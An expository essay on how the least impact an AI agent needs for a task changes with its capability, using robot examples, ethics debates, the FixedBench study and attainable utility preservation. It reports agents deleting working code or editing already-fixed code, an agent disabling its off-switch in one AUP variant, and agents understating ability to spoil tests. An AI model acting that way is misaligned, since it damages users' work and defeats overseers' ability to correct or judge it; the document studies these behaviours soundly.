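# How the least impact an AI agent needs to complete a task changes as the agent becomes more capable

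## The least impact a task requires, and why it depends on who does it

AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or moving objects, as well as answering questions. Nearly every task they carry out changes something besides the result the user wanted, and much safety research concerns changes that the task did not need. How much change a task needs depends on the agent as well as the task, because an agent can choose only among the methods it has. The *necessary impact* of a task for a given agent is the smallest impact that agent could have while completing it, and this changes as agents become more capable.

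*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures by AI coding assistants, describes an eight-hour session in which an assistant deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines of replacements that did not work, and the whole system failed. Even if the replacements had worked, the owner might still ask whether the assistant had to delete so much. A good programmer might have fixed the fault by changing ten lines. If the assistant knew no method except wholesale rewriting, the deletion would have been necessary for that assistant, but it is not obvious that this should count in its favour.

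### Defining the minimum

A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet during the task. An agent's *repertoire* is the set of policies that it counts as able to carry out. Deciding what "able" should mean here is difficult.

An *impact measure* is a rule that assigns a number to how much a policy changes the world compared with a *baseline*. The baseline is another course of events, usually the one that would follow if the agent did nothing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early list of research problems about accidents with AI, explains the problem with comparing the world after the task to the world before it. An agent penalized for every change from the starting state has a reason to stop other people from changing things too. With a do-nothing baseline, the agent isn't penalized for what would have happened anyway. But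 "doing nothing" can be hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box isn't really being passive. The baseline also doesn't have to be a good outcome. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) treats it as what happens by default, so that the agent is held responsible only for what it caused.

Researchers have proposed many impact measures. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), for example, penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. A simpler measure would count broken objects. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that measuring impact also requires a model of the world that predicts what each action will do. In practice, the agent uses its own model, which is imperfect.

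Doing nothing has no impact at all, so a search for the gentlest policy would always end there unless something ruled it out. That is the job of the *success threshold*: a policy counts only if it completes the task with a probability of at least 95%. The necessary impact of agent A is then

$$N(A) = \min \{\, I(\pi) \;:\; \pi \in R(A),\; P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \ge 0.95 \,\}$$

where R(A) is A's repertoire, π is a policy and I(π) is the expected impact of that policy, meaning the average over the ways things might turn out, weighted by how probable each one is. If a method usually has an impact of 10, but one time in ten goes wrong and has an impact of 30, its expected impact is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12. If nothing in the repertoire reaches 95%, N(A) has no value, and A is the wrong agent for the job.

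An agent's *excess impact* is the impact of its actions minus N(A). Its *allowance* is the amount of impact it may have while doing a task without penalty or blame. The natural first proposal is to set the allowance equal to N(A), so that each agent is penalized or blamed only for its excess impact.

### Three robots and a drain

A drain under a tiled floor is blocked, and three robots are available to clear it. Robot A can only break the floor, which has an impact of 40. Robot B can also lift the tiles and put them back, which has an impact of 12. Robot C can do both and can also work through an access hatch, which has an impact of 3. These are expected impacts on some agreed scale, measured against a baseline in which the robot stays in its dock. Every method clears the drain at least 95% of the time.

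| Robot | Methods in its repertoire | Necessary impact | Excess if it breaks the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | break the floor (40) | 40 | 40 − 40 = 0 |
| B | break the floor (40), lift the tiles (12) | 12 | 40 − 12 = 28 |
| C | break the floor (40), lift the tiles (12), use the hatch (3) | 3 | 40 − 3 = 37 |

If each robot breaks the floor, the owner is left with the same rubble every time, but the excess is 0 for robot A, 28 for robot B and 37 for robot C. With the allowance set at N(A), robot A exactly meets its limit, and robot C exceeds its allowance by more than ten times that allowance.

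These figures depend on the threshold. If the hatch method cleared the drain only 90% of the time, it would be excluded from the comparison, robot C's necessary impact would rise to 12, and its excess for the broken floor would fall to 28. The excess also depends on luck. If the 12 for lifting tiles is the average worked out above, robot B could choose its gentlest method, have the one bad day in ten, and end with an impact of 30 and an excess of 18. An overseer who wants to judge the robot's choice rather than its luck should use the expected impact of the chosen policy instead of the actual damage.

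The cleared drain is itself a change from the baseline, but counting it would barely affect the excess. Every policy that meets the threshold almost always clears the drain, so counting the cleared drain as 5 points would add about 5 to both each method's impact and the minimum.

### Unnecessary for whom?

The formula is a precise interpretation of an idea that circulated for years in looser words, and it is not quoted from any of the idea's sources.

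Amodei and colleagues described a robot that must move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking that vase, but a room holds many things that a robot might break, and nobody can list them all. They suggested that the designer really wanted the robot to do the task while avoiding side effects "to the extent possible". They sketched two approaches, a preference for methods with minimal side effects and a limited "budget" of impact. N(A) is an exact version of the minimum in the first approach, and an allowance is a budget like the one in the second.

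Arbital's *Low impact*, a page from an online encyclopedia with much material on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that paints all the world's cars pink. The AI should do this with a "minimum footprint", which rules out self-replicating nanotechnology that keeps replicating after the last car is painted. The page also considers an AI that must cure cancer and minimize its impact subject to that constraint, a problem with nearly the same form as the formula. The page measures impact as the expected distance between the outcome of a policy and the outcome of doing nothing.

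In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. If an agent has to cross a room with a vase in the middle, breaking the vase is a side effect because the agent could have walked around it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the vase with the eggs in an omelette. Breaking either is irreversible, but an omelette requires broken eggs, so an agent making one should break the eggs and spare the vase.

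They produce that behaviour by giving the agent its task reward minus β times its impact, where β is a number the designer picks, without finding a minimum impact. Suppose that the detour round the vase loses the agent 1 point of reward, that an omelette earns it 100, and that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each have an impact of 5. With β at 1, the agent walks round the vase, because the penalty of 5 is larger than the 1 point lost on the detour, and it breaks the eggs, because 100 is larger than 5. With β at 0.1, the penalty for the vase falls to 0.5 and the agent walks straight through it. Under this scheme, an impact counts as necessary if the reward it brings exceeds the penalty, whereas under N(A) necessity depends on what the agent can do. If the agent could have gone round the vase and still succeeded 95% of the time, it broke the vase unnecessarily, however much time it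 saved.

Neither version specifies which agent the impact must be unnecessary for. An agent that can steer can avoid the vase, but a robot that can only roll forward in a straight line cannot. Even the number of eggs that must be broken to make an omelette depends on the cook. For a three-egg omelette, a skilled cook breaks three eggs, while a cook who drops two in every five should expect to break five.

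*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes how seagulls standing on a road in Boston brought self-driving cars to a halt. The cars could have edged forward until the birds took off, but they lacked that knowledge until their developers added it later. Before the update, the hold-up was part of the least impact those cars could have had on that street. The update reduced that minimum by making the hold-up avoidable, although the birds and the road had not changed.

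The nearest formal precedent comes from planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading to a goal. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a plan as change-minimizing if no other plan for the same problem leaves the world closer to how it began. Klassen and colleagues also scored plans by how many goals they put out of other agents' reach, and for this they compared a plan only with others that the acting agent could execute. In their example, a robot truck contaminates every square it touches with oil, and animals cannot enter contaminated squares. Driving straight to the factory blocks three goals in total for a beaver and a raccoon. The truck can also clean up to three squares, and a plan that uses this ability blocks only one goal. If these are the best plans with and without cleaning, the straight drive has an excess of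 2 for a truck that can clean and 0 for a truck that cannot. Klassen and colleagues needed no success threshold because the outcome of every action in their setting is certain. They also did not have to choose between the starting state and inaction as a baseline, because nothing in that setting changes until an agent acts.

The informal idea is still used in practice. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), which explains the company's public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its side effects. The October 2026 revision of that description keeps a principle headed "Control and communicate side effects", though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets that OpenAI lowered it to a level that users can override.

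### An excuse for the weak, opacity in the strong

An excess of 0 is a fair measure of robot A's choice of method, because robot A had no other, but it is a poor measure of the damage to the floor or of the decision to send robot A. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that users may accept a system's side effects once they learn that these are unavoidable. Their example of an unavoidable effect is a car that drives through puddles when every road to its destination has them. The excuse seems sound there because no driver could do better, but it is much weaker when any competent driver would have found a dry road and this one could not. An allowance equal to N(A) treats the two cases alike. It also gives a less capable robot a better score for the same damage. Removing robot C's hatch tool and tile lifter would lower its excess for breaking the floor from 37 to 0, with no benefit to the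 owner.

Some definitions of damage don't depend on the agent's skill. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 201 tasks for agents that use software tools, counts anything an agent writes outside what the user authorized as collateral damage. By that standard, robot A's broken floor would count as collateral damage if the owner had never agreed to it, whatever tools the robot had.

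Another difficulty is that the owner can calculate Robot C's excess of 37 only by knowing that its minimum is 3, which requires knowing about the hatch. If the owner doesn't know about the hatch and Robot C lifts the tiles, the work looks careful compared with using a hammer. The excess is 12 − 3 = 9, but nobody notices it. With a more capable agent, the unnoticed excess could be far larger. Arbital lists among the foreseeable difficulties with low-impact AI that an advanced system will have more ways of reducing its impact than people can imagine and check. Such a system may have a definite minimum, but its *overseer*, the person or system that must judge whether its impact was acceptable, may be unable to work it out without relying on the agent's own account of what it could have done.

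## What an agent counts as able to do

Which policies are in an agent's repertoire depends on what "able" means. The word has several ordinary meanings, and the least impact a robot needs to complete a task can differ greatly from one meaning to another.

### Four readings of "able"

Suppose the owner of the blocked drain sends for a fourth robot, D. Like robot C, it can break the floor with a hammer (an impact of 40), lift the tiles (12) or reach through the hatch (3). It also carries a flexible rod, and clearing the drain from the sink with it would have an impact of only 1.

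On a physical reading, robot D is able to do whatever its tools and permissions allow. Some sequence of arm movements would thread the rod down the sink and clear the drain every time, and the motors can make those movements. Its necessary impact is therefore 1.

On a reliability reading, a method counts only if the robot would succeed with it at least 95% of the time when told to use it. Robot D's grip slips, so it gets the rod round the bend in the pipe only 60% of the time. It succeeds 97% of the time using the hatch, so its necessary impact is 3.

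On a search reading, the robot must also be able to find the method within its time and computing budget. Robot D's planner has ten minutes and looks only for ways to reach the pipe from directly above. It finds the hammer and the tile lifter but not the hatch, so the minimum impact is 12.

On a prediction reading, the repertoire contains only what the robot would do if asked to clear the drain. Robot D would use the hammer because that is quickest, so the minimum impact is 40.

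| Reading | A method counts if robot D... | Gentlest method that counts | Necessary impact | Excess if it breaks the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | has the tools and permissions for it | rod | 1 | 39 |
| Reliability | succeeds with it 95% of the time when told to use it | hatch | 3 | 37 |
| Search | also finds it within ten minutes | tile lifter | 12 | 28 |
| Prediction | would in fact use it | hammer | 40 | 0 |

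The differences between these minimums split the 39 points of excess on the physical reading into three parts. Two points come from the poor grip (3 − 1), 9 from the narrow planner (12 − 3), and 28 from choosing the hammer over a gentler method that the planner had already found (40 − 12). The owner might raise the first 11 points with the manufacturer. The other 28 are plainly due to carelessness, but the prediction reading doesn't count them as excess.

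They would disappear for any agent, because a repertoire of one policy always gives an excess of 0, however destructive the policy is, as it did for robot A. The prediction reading also makes the minimum depend on how the user words the request. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests in which a project's written instructions conflicted with its existing code. Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, rewrote working code to match the instructions in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines in those 20. After the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, it did not do this in any run.

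Under the search reading, an agent that carelessly fails to look for lower-impact plans is excused for the extra impact. If robot D's planner stopped after one minute, having found only the hammer, the minimum would rise from 12 to 40 and the excess for the broken floor would fall to 0. A manufacturer could therefore increase the impact its robot is allowed by giving it less time to plan.

The physical reading gives no agent an excuse, but only because it ignores skill. A coding agent acts mostly by writing text, and it can physically write any text. All coding agents with the same permissions would therefore have the same minimum impact for fixing a given bug, set by the lowest-impact correct fix that anyone could type. An agent locked out of a system would even count as able to type the right password on its first try. On this reading, an agent's minimum would not change as it became more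 capable, unless it also gained tools or permissions.

Philosophers have debated similar definitions of what a person is able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) starts its survey with the view that a person is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. This is close to the reliability reading, and two counterexamples show why that reading needs a success rate. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses was still able to make it. A hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime doesn't have the ability to hit it. Jaster's more recent account instead requires success in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which the person intends to act.

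Another of the Encyclopedia's examples, from Keith Lehrer, illustrates the difference between the reliability reading and the search reading. Someone with a pathological aversion to red candy would take a piece if they chose to, but cannot make that choice. Similarly, Robot D would succeed with the hatch if it tried, but nothing in its planning leads it to try.

Researchers who study language models make some of the same distinctions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a capability by a threshold on the probability of success under a fixed computing budget, to exclude lucky guesses. This definition combines reliability with a limit on search. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. A latent capability can belong to the repertoire on the reliability reading even if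 the model would never use it unprompted.

The reliability reading is probably the best default for judging what an agent did. It lets the minimum depend on the agent's skill without rewarding a careless search. It is somewhat harsh, since it counts 9 points against robot D for missing a method that its planner could not have found. It also requires a test in which someone tells the agent which method to use and counts the successes, and an agent that understates its ability would invalidate the test.

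### The best it could do, or what it would do

A related dispute in ethics is about whether people's predictable failings affect what they ought to do. *Possibilism* judges an act by the best course of action it could be part of, and *actualism* judges it by what the person would go on to do. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith devised the case in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter (1986) gave their own version in *Oughts, options, and actualism*.

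In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the professor must decide whether to agree to review a student's paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and does the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If the professor declines, someone else will give the student mediocre comments, and the student will get a second-rate offer. If the professor agrees but doesn't do the review, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to do the review but, having agreed, would not. Possibilists conclude that the professor ought to agree, and actualists that the professor ought to decline.

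A robot can be in the same situation. If Robot E starts by lifting the tiles, it will clear the drain with a total impact of 12. If it starts by opening the hatch, it could clear the drain slowly, for a total of 3, but it would in fact clear it fast and burst the pipe, for a total of 60. The possibilist minimum is therefore 3, while the actualist minimum is 12, because on the actualist view opening the hatch has an impact of 60.

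If robot E lifts the tiles, its excess is 9 by the possibilist figure and 0 by the actualist one. If it opens the hatch and bursts the pipe, the figures are 57 and 48. So actualism is stricter than the prediction reading, which would put the excess at 0 in both cases. It takes the robot's later conduct as given but leaves the first step open. In general, as long as every course meets the success threshold,

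$$N_{\text{possibilist}} \le N_{\text{actualist}} \le I(\text{what the agent does}).$$

The actualist minimum is the lowest impact among the courses that would follow each possible first step. The possibilist minimum cannot be higher, because it is the lowest impact among all the courses the agent could take, including these. The actualist minimum cannot be higher than the impact of what the agent actually does, because that is one of the courses actualists compare. For robot E with the burst pipe, the possibilist minimum is 3, the actualist minimum is 12, and the impact of what the robot actually does is 60.

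According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two camps can agree about what the professor can do but disagree about which of those things should count as options. Most of the debate concerns failings of character, but the entry notes that the same situation can arise from ignorance or a lack of dexterity, which are more natural failings to attribute to a robot.

The main objection to possibilism is that acting on its advice can bring about the worst outcome. If an owner orders robot E to open the hatch because E could clear the drain that way with an impact of 3, a pipe bursts. Possibilists reply that there are also conditional obligations. For example, given that the professor won't do the review, the professor ought to decline.

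Critics of actualism object that it excuses people too easily. The professor escapes a duty to help the student simply by being unreliable, and robot E gets an allowance of 12 instead of 3 because it is rough with pipes. If it were also rough with tiles, so that lifting them had an impact of 20, its allowance would rise to 20.

Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they accepted both that the professor ought to decline and that the professor ought to agree and then do the review. The first verdict comes from comparing only the choices open at that moment, and the second from comparing whole courses of action. In a passage reproduced in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they write that the right set of options "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to".

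An overseer must answer both questions. The owner needs the actualist figure when deciding what to tell robot E to do, because the pipe will burst even though the robot could have avoided damaging it. The possibilist figure is more useful afterwards, when the owner is deciding how much of the damage to attribute to the robot's conduct.

A middle position, *securitism*, counts a course of action as an option only if the agent can secure it through what it intends now. If robot E could set itself a speed limit at the start that would still hold once the hatch was open, the slow job would count and the minimum would be 3. If nothing it did at the start would keep it slow, the minimum would be 12. An engineer can test which of these is true of a machine.

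### FixedBench: 200 bugs that were already fixed

For most real tasks, nobody knows the lowest-impact method the agent could have used, so when an agent has more impact than necessary, it is hard to tell whether it was unable to do better or careless. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which the lowest-impact method is to change nothing. Its benchmark, FixedBench, uses 200 bug reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real problems, vetted by human engineers, from open-source Python projects. Before each run, the researchers apply the correct fix and record it as the latest entry in the project's version history, then give the agent the original bug report, which is now outdated.

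The right response is an empty patch, a submission with no code edits, and any agent can submit one. Gloaguen and colleagues ignored changes to tests, comments and documentation and counted any other edit as a failure. If impact is the number of lines of working code changed, every agent's necessary impact is 0 on both the physical and the reliability readings, so any change to working code is excess.

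In tests, five models made unneeded edits in 35% to 65% of cases. Such edits may well matter, since *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), a study of agents' patches for real bugs, found that 89% of the unneeded pieces of code it probed changed how the program behaved.

Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone.

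| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or make no changes if it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Compared with giving the models only the bug report, adding permission to make no changes raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 28 percentage points and Sonnet 4.6's by 15.5. Telling the models to reproduce the bug, without that permission, barely changed Sonnet 4.6's score and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's. The instructions did not significantly change either model's success rate on ordinary, unfixed bugs.

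On the prediction reading, GPT-5.4 mini would count as able to do different things when told to edit than when told that it may abstain, even though its skills are the same in both cases. The reliability reading gives the more sensible answer that the model could leave working code alone all along but in many runs did not.

Part of the problem was that the models failed to discover that the bug was gone. When the researchers deleted the version history and left the agents to set up the software themselves, correct abstention on the bare report fell to 50.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. But with permission to abstain, the models still reached 72.9% and 85.0% under those conditions, so they could usually do the checking when the instructions asked for it.

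Records of Sonnet 4.6's runs also support this. When told only to reproduce and fix the bug, it recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%. So in at least 14% of runs, it recognised the fix and edited the code anyway. When allowed to abstain, it recognised the fix about as often, in 81.0% of runs, and left the code alone in 80.5%. The recognition figures are approximate because GPT-5.4 labelled the runs, and its labels did not always match the human labels used to check them.

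In a blog post about a related set of 235 tasks, ETH SRI Lab, the research group behind the benchmark, describes a run in which the model GLM-5 found that an earlier change had already fixed the reported bug. The model then changed unrelated code to fix a bug that did not exist. The group blames training that rewards models for producing patches but not for concluding that no patch is needed. The group also found that models' scores on these tasks did not correspond to their coding ability.

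A shortage of thinking does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Gloaguen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini only the bug report and ran it at four levels of reasoning effort. It correctly abstained 61.5% of the time at the lowest level and 65.8% at the highest. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so more reasoning may have helped slightly, but it helped much less than one sentence giving the model permission to abstain.

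Later work with newer models found a similar gap between what agents discover and what they do. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents repair tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove. In nearly all runs, agents found enough evidence of the obstacle whether or not they had a tool for handing the problem to a human, but those with the tool stopped much sooner. The tool made no significant difference when the reported bug was already absent, the condition closest to FixedBench, but agents didn't need help in those runs, and the tool was a way to ask for it.

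Permission to abstain also made the models more likely to leave broken code alone. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared 150 further cases in which a weaker model had tried and failed to fix the bug. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in about 77%. With permission to abstain, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. The bugs were hard, and the models repaired only about a quarter of them even without the weaker model's faulty patch. With the patch in place, Sonnet 4.6 repaired 8.7% when given only the bug report and 6.0% when also given permission to abstain.

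Being able to leave code alone is therefore different from being able to tell when it should be left alone. The philosopher Anthony Kenny made a similar point in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Given a pack of cards, Kenny could pick out on request a card that was either red or black, but he could not pick out a red one on request. Similarly, an agent may be able to submit an empty patch or an edit, but unable to submit whichever one the code needs.

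This affects the minimum once the agent faces more than one kind of report. Suppose that half the reports in a queue are outdated and half describe bugs that an earlier patch failed to fix. An agent that never edits anything has no impact, but it completes only 50% of the tasks and so misses the 95% threshold. To pass, it needs a policy that leaves the code alone when the report is outdated and repairs it when the bug remains. On the physical reading such a policy exists, because an agent can type any patch. On the reliability reading neither model had one under any of the instructions that Gloaguen and colleagues tried on both kinds of report. The models' necessary impact is therefore undefined for the mixed queue, although it is 0 for each outdated report taken alone.

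## How the minimum moves as an agent gains skill

A model with better judgement than those tested in FixedBench could handle the mixed queue of bug reports, so the task would have a necessary impact for that model. On tasks that an agent can already do, new skills should lower the minimum, which is 40 for robot A and 3 for robot C. Under the right conditions, new skills can never raise the minimum, but real agents break several of those conditions.

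### A two-line proof

Let A′ be a later version of agent A. Suppose that A′ can carry out every policy that A could, and that the task, the impact measure and the 95% threshold stay the same. Then every policy with which A could complete the task is also open to A′, with the same impact and the same chance of success. The smallest number in a list cannot go up when someone adds more numbers to the list, so

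$$N(A') \le N(A).$$

The proof also works under a weaker assumption, that A′ keeps the policy that set A's minimum or replaces it with one that has no more impact. The weaker assumption matters because a robot that has learned to lift tiles neatly may no longer be able to lift them clumsily.

Most new skills don't change the minimum. If robot C learns to lever up the floor with a crowbar, at an impact of 25, its minimum is still 3. Even a skill that does change the minimum may have no effect for a long time and then lower it suddenly. If practice slowly raises robot D's success rate with the rod from 60% to 94%, its minimum stays at 3, but at 95% it drops to 1. The excess from using the hatch then rises from 0 to 2.

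### Newer agents that have lost a skill

Neural networks can lose old skills while they learn new ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even when the average score improves. Suppose an old model can do 80 of 100 tasks and its successor can do 90. The successor may still fail 5 of the original 80 if it can do 15 of the 20 that the old model couldn't. For the successor, those 5 tasks have no minimum impact, because it can't complete them.

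In a milder case, a new version of robot C has stronger arms that no longer fit through the hatch, so its minimum for the drain rises from 3 to 12. If the allowance follows the minimum, the new robot may lift the tiles without penalty, although its predecessor would have had an excess of 9 for the same work. A safety rule can also raise the minimum from 3 to 12, for example if the manufacturer forbids its robots to open hatches after a few of them damaged pipes.

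Software agents can partly remedy this. If the new model can hand a task to the old one, and can identify when to do so, the old model's policies are still available to it and the inequality holds again.

### Smaller allowances that add up to more

The inequality applies only to tasks the old agent could already do. A more capable agent can also do tasks the old one couldn't, and each of these adds a new impact allowance. For example, if a building's owner replaces an old maintenance robot with a better one, the new robot gets an allowance for each job the old one couldn't do.

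| Task | Old robot's allowance | New robot's allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the drain | 12 | 3 |
| Replace a tap | 8 | 4 |
| Replace the water main | none (it cannot do this) | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 37 |

The two old allowances fall by 9 and 4, but the new task adds 30, so the total rises by 30 − 13 = 17. In general, the total grows whenever the allowances for new tasks exceed the reductions in the old ones. That seems likely for agents that improve quickly, since the tasks they could not do before tend to be ambitious.

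Speed has a similar effect. A robot that clears 10 drains a day with an impact allowance of 12 per drain has a daily allowance of 120, while a faster robot that clears 60 a day at 3 per drain has a daily allowance of 180.

This need not be bad, since the owner may badly want a new water main and consider an impact of 30 acceptable. But shrinking allowances on individual tasks don't show that the agent's overall effect on the world is shrinking.

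The intended result also counts towards an allowance, even though it barely affects the excess. Arbital lists some consequences of curing cancer that nobody would want an AI to prevent, such as lower hospital income and a larger world population. Unless the measure exempts these consequences, an agent that can cure cancer must have a very large impact to do so, however gently it works.

### A better view of the consequences

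The proof also assumed that the impact of each policy is known, but the agent has to estimate it, and a more capable agent usually has a better model of the world.

Suppose working through the hatch floods the flat below, so its true impact is 25. Robot C's model covers only the room it is in, so the robot estimates the impact at 3. After an upgrade, the model includes the flat below, and the robot sees that lifting the tiles, with an impact of 12, is its lowest-impact method.

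| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated minimum | 3 | 12 |
| Method the robot chooses | hatch | lift the tiles |
| True impact of that method | 25 | 12 |
| True minimum | 12 | 12 |

The estimated minimum quadruples even though the drain, the floor and the robot's tools have not changed. The actual damage falls by more than half. An overseer who saw only the estimates would conclude that the robot had become more destructive.

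Arbital calls this kind of problem a context change, in which a measure that works while an AI is weak stops working once the AI understands more. One of its examples is a measure that counts how many things an action affects, however slightly. A weak AI might think most of its actions affect only a few objects, but a stronger one would know that even a twitching thumb has a minute gravitational effect on atoms across the galaxy. Every policy then gets the same maximum impact score, so the agent behaves as though it had no impact penalty.

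The necessary impact would also rise as the agent learns more about the effects of its actions. In a model of the world with 1,000 variables, breaking the floor might seem to affect 40 of them and using the hatch 3, so breaking the floor has an excess impact of 37. Once the agent realizes that every action affects all 1,000 variables, its minimum becomes 1,000 and the excess falls to 0. The most knowledgeable robot would therefore be fully excused, like robot A.

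A measure based on the size of changes can fail in a similar way when small disturbances grow, as they do in the weather. If any action will eventually rearrange the atmosphere, deliberately causing a hurricane may score no worse than opening a window. Counting only the effects the agent can foresee might fix this, but Arbital raises the concern that it would permit an AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. It would also bring back the problem with robot C's flooded flat, since the robot that could not foresee the flood would get the lower score.

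A stronger agent may also start to consider remote possibilities. If robot C comes to believe that opening the hatch has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with an impact of 10 million, the expected impact of that method rises by 10, from 3 to 13. Lifting the tiles then has the lower expected impact. This change is an improvement only if the disaster is a real possibility, which an overseer could find hard to check.

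### AUP, a measure that depends on the agent's abilities

In the examples so far, an action's true impact didn't depend on who performed it, but under attainable utility preservation (AUP) it does, because AUP measures impact by how much the action changes what the agent itself could achieve.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, start from a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't pursue but uses to measure its impact. For each goal *i*, the agent estimates Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a), which is how well it could do at that goal if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then pursued the goal as well as possible. It makes the same estimate for doing nothing, written ∅. It then adds up the differences, counting gains and losses alike, and divides by its total ability if it does nothing:

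$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The agent tries to maximize its task reward minus λ times this penalty, where λ is a number the designer picks.

For example, suppose robot B has three auxiliary goals: showing off a tiled floor, keeping the room dry and carrying parcels across it. The numbers are the robot's estimates of how well it could do at each goal after each action.

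| Action | Tiled floor | Dry room | Parcels | Total change | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the floor | 2 | 6 | 12 | 8 + 4 + 8 = 20 | 20/40 = 0.5 |
| Lift the tiles | 9 | 10 | 19 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 2/40 = 0.05 |
| Fit a second arm | 12 | 12 | 26 | 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 | 10/40 = 0.25 |

Suppose clearing the drain earns 1 point with the hammer and 0.9 by lifting the tiles, which takes longer. With λ at 1, the hammer is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and lifting the tiles is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the robot lifts the tiles. If λ is below about 0.22, the robot uses the hammer and breaks the floor.

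An agent can learn to avoid damage without being told what to protect. Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals at random, and in one of their small grid worlds, five were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck for good. Turner explained in a 2021 AXRP interview that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, an agent that dies can achieve none of them, and one that becomes faster can probably do better at many.

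The penalty covers the second arm, even though it makes the robot better at everything, because people must be able to correct an agent as well as give it new goals. Turner and colleagues tested this with an agent that would be shut down unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps. Under a version of AUP that penalized only losses of ability, the agent disabled the switch, because staying on took no ability away from it. Under the full version, which looked several steps ahead, the agent left the switch alone.

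Looking ahead matters because some gains arrive late. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which is worth 1 point per step, with each step counting for 0.4% less than the one before. An agent that disables the off switch now can expect 250 points. If it waits one step, it can expect 249, only 1 less, because it can still disable the switch on the next step. But if the agent compares disabling the switch now with waiting until the shutdown has happened, the difference is close to 250.

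### The same hammer in more capable hands

If AUP is the impact measure, an agent's skill affects its minimum impact both by determining which policies are in its repertoire and by changing the impact of each one. The proof then fails, because the impacts of policies already in the repertoire can change when the agent gains new ones.

Penalties can fall as an agent gains skill. Suppose robot F can lay a new floor in an hour and otherwise has the same abilities as robot B. After breaking the floor, it could still score 9, 10 and 19 on the three goals, so its penalty is 0.05, a tenth of robot B's. With λ at 1, the hammer is now worth 0.95, so robot F breaks the floor. The formula does not require it to lay a new one, and if it doesn't, an owner who cannot lay floors is left with the same rubble as before.

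The minimum can also rise as an agent gains skill. Suppose robot G has all of robot B's methods and can also restore antique tiles, and that tile restoration is added as a fourth auxiliary goal. Robot B scores 0 on this goal whatever happens. Robot G scores 10 if it does nothing and 6 if it lifts the tiles, because lifting chips the glaze. Its penalty for lifting them is (2 + 4)/50 = 0.12, against 0.05 for robot B. If lifting the tiles is the lowest-impact method either robot has, robot G has the higher minimum, even though it can do everything robot B can.

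AXRP host Daniel Filan asked Turner why AUP uses the robot's abilities when the harm of a broken vase is that its owner can no longer use it. Turner replied that a large part of the reason was convenience, since it is hard to specify everything a person can do. Also, as long as people can redirect the robot, they can get done at least roughly what it can do. With Robot F, this reasoning fails unless the owner can order a new floor and knows that one is available.

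*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the agent's estimates of its own abilities with scores from separate overseers, such as smaller models or simple safety checks. An agent's skill at repairs would then lower its penalty only if that skill changed the overseers' scores.

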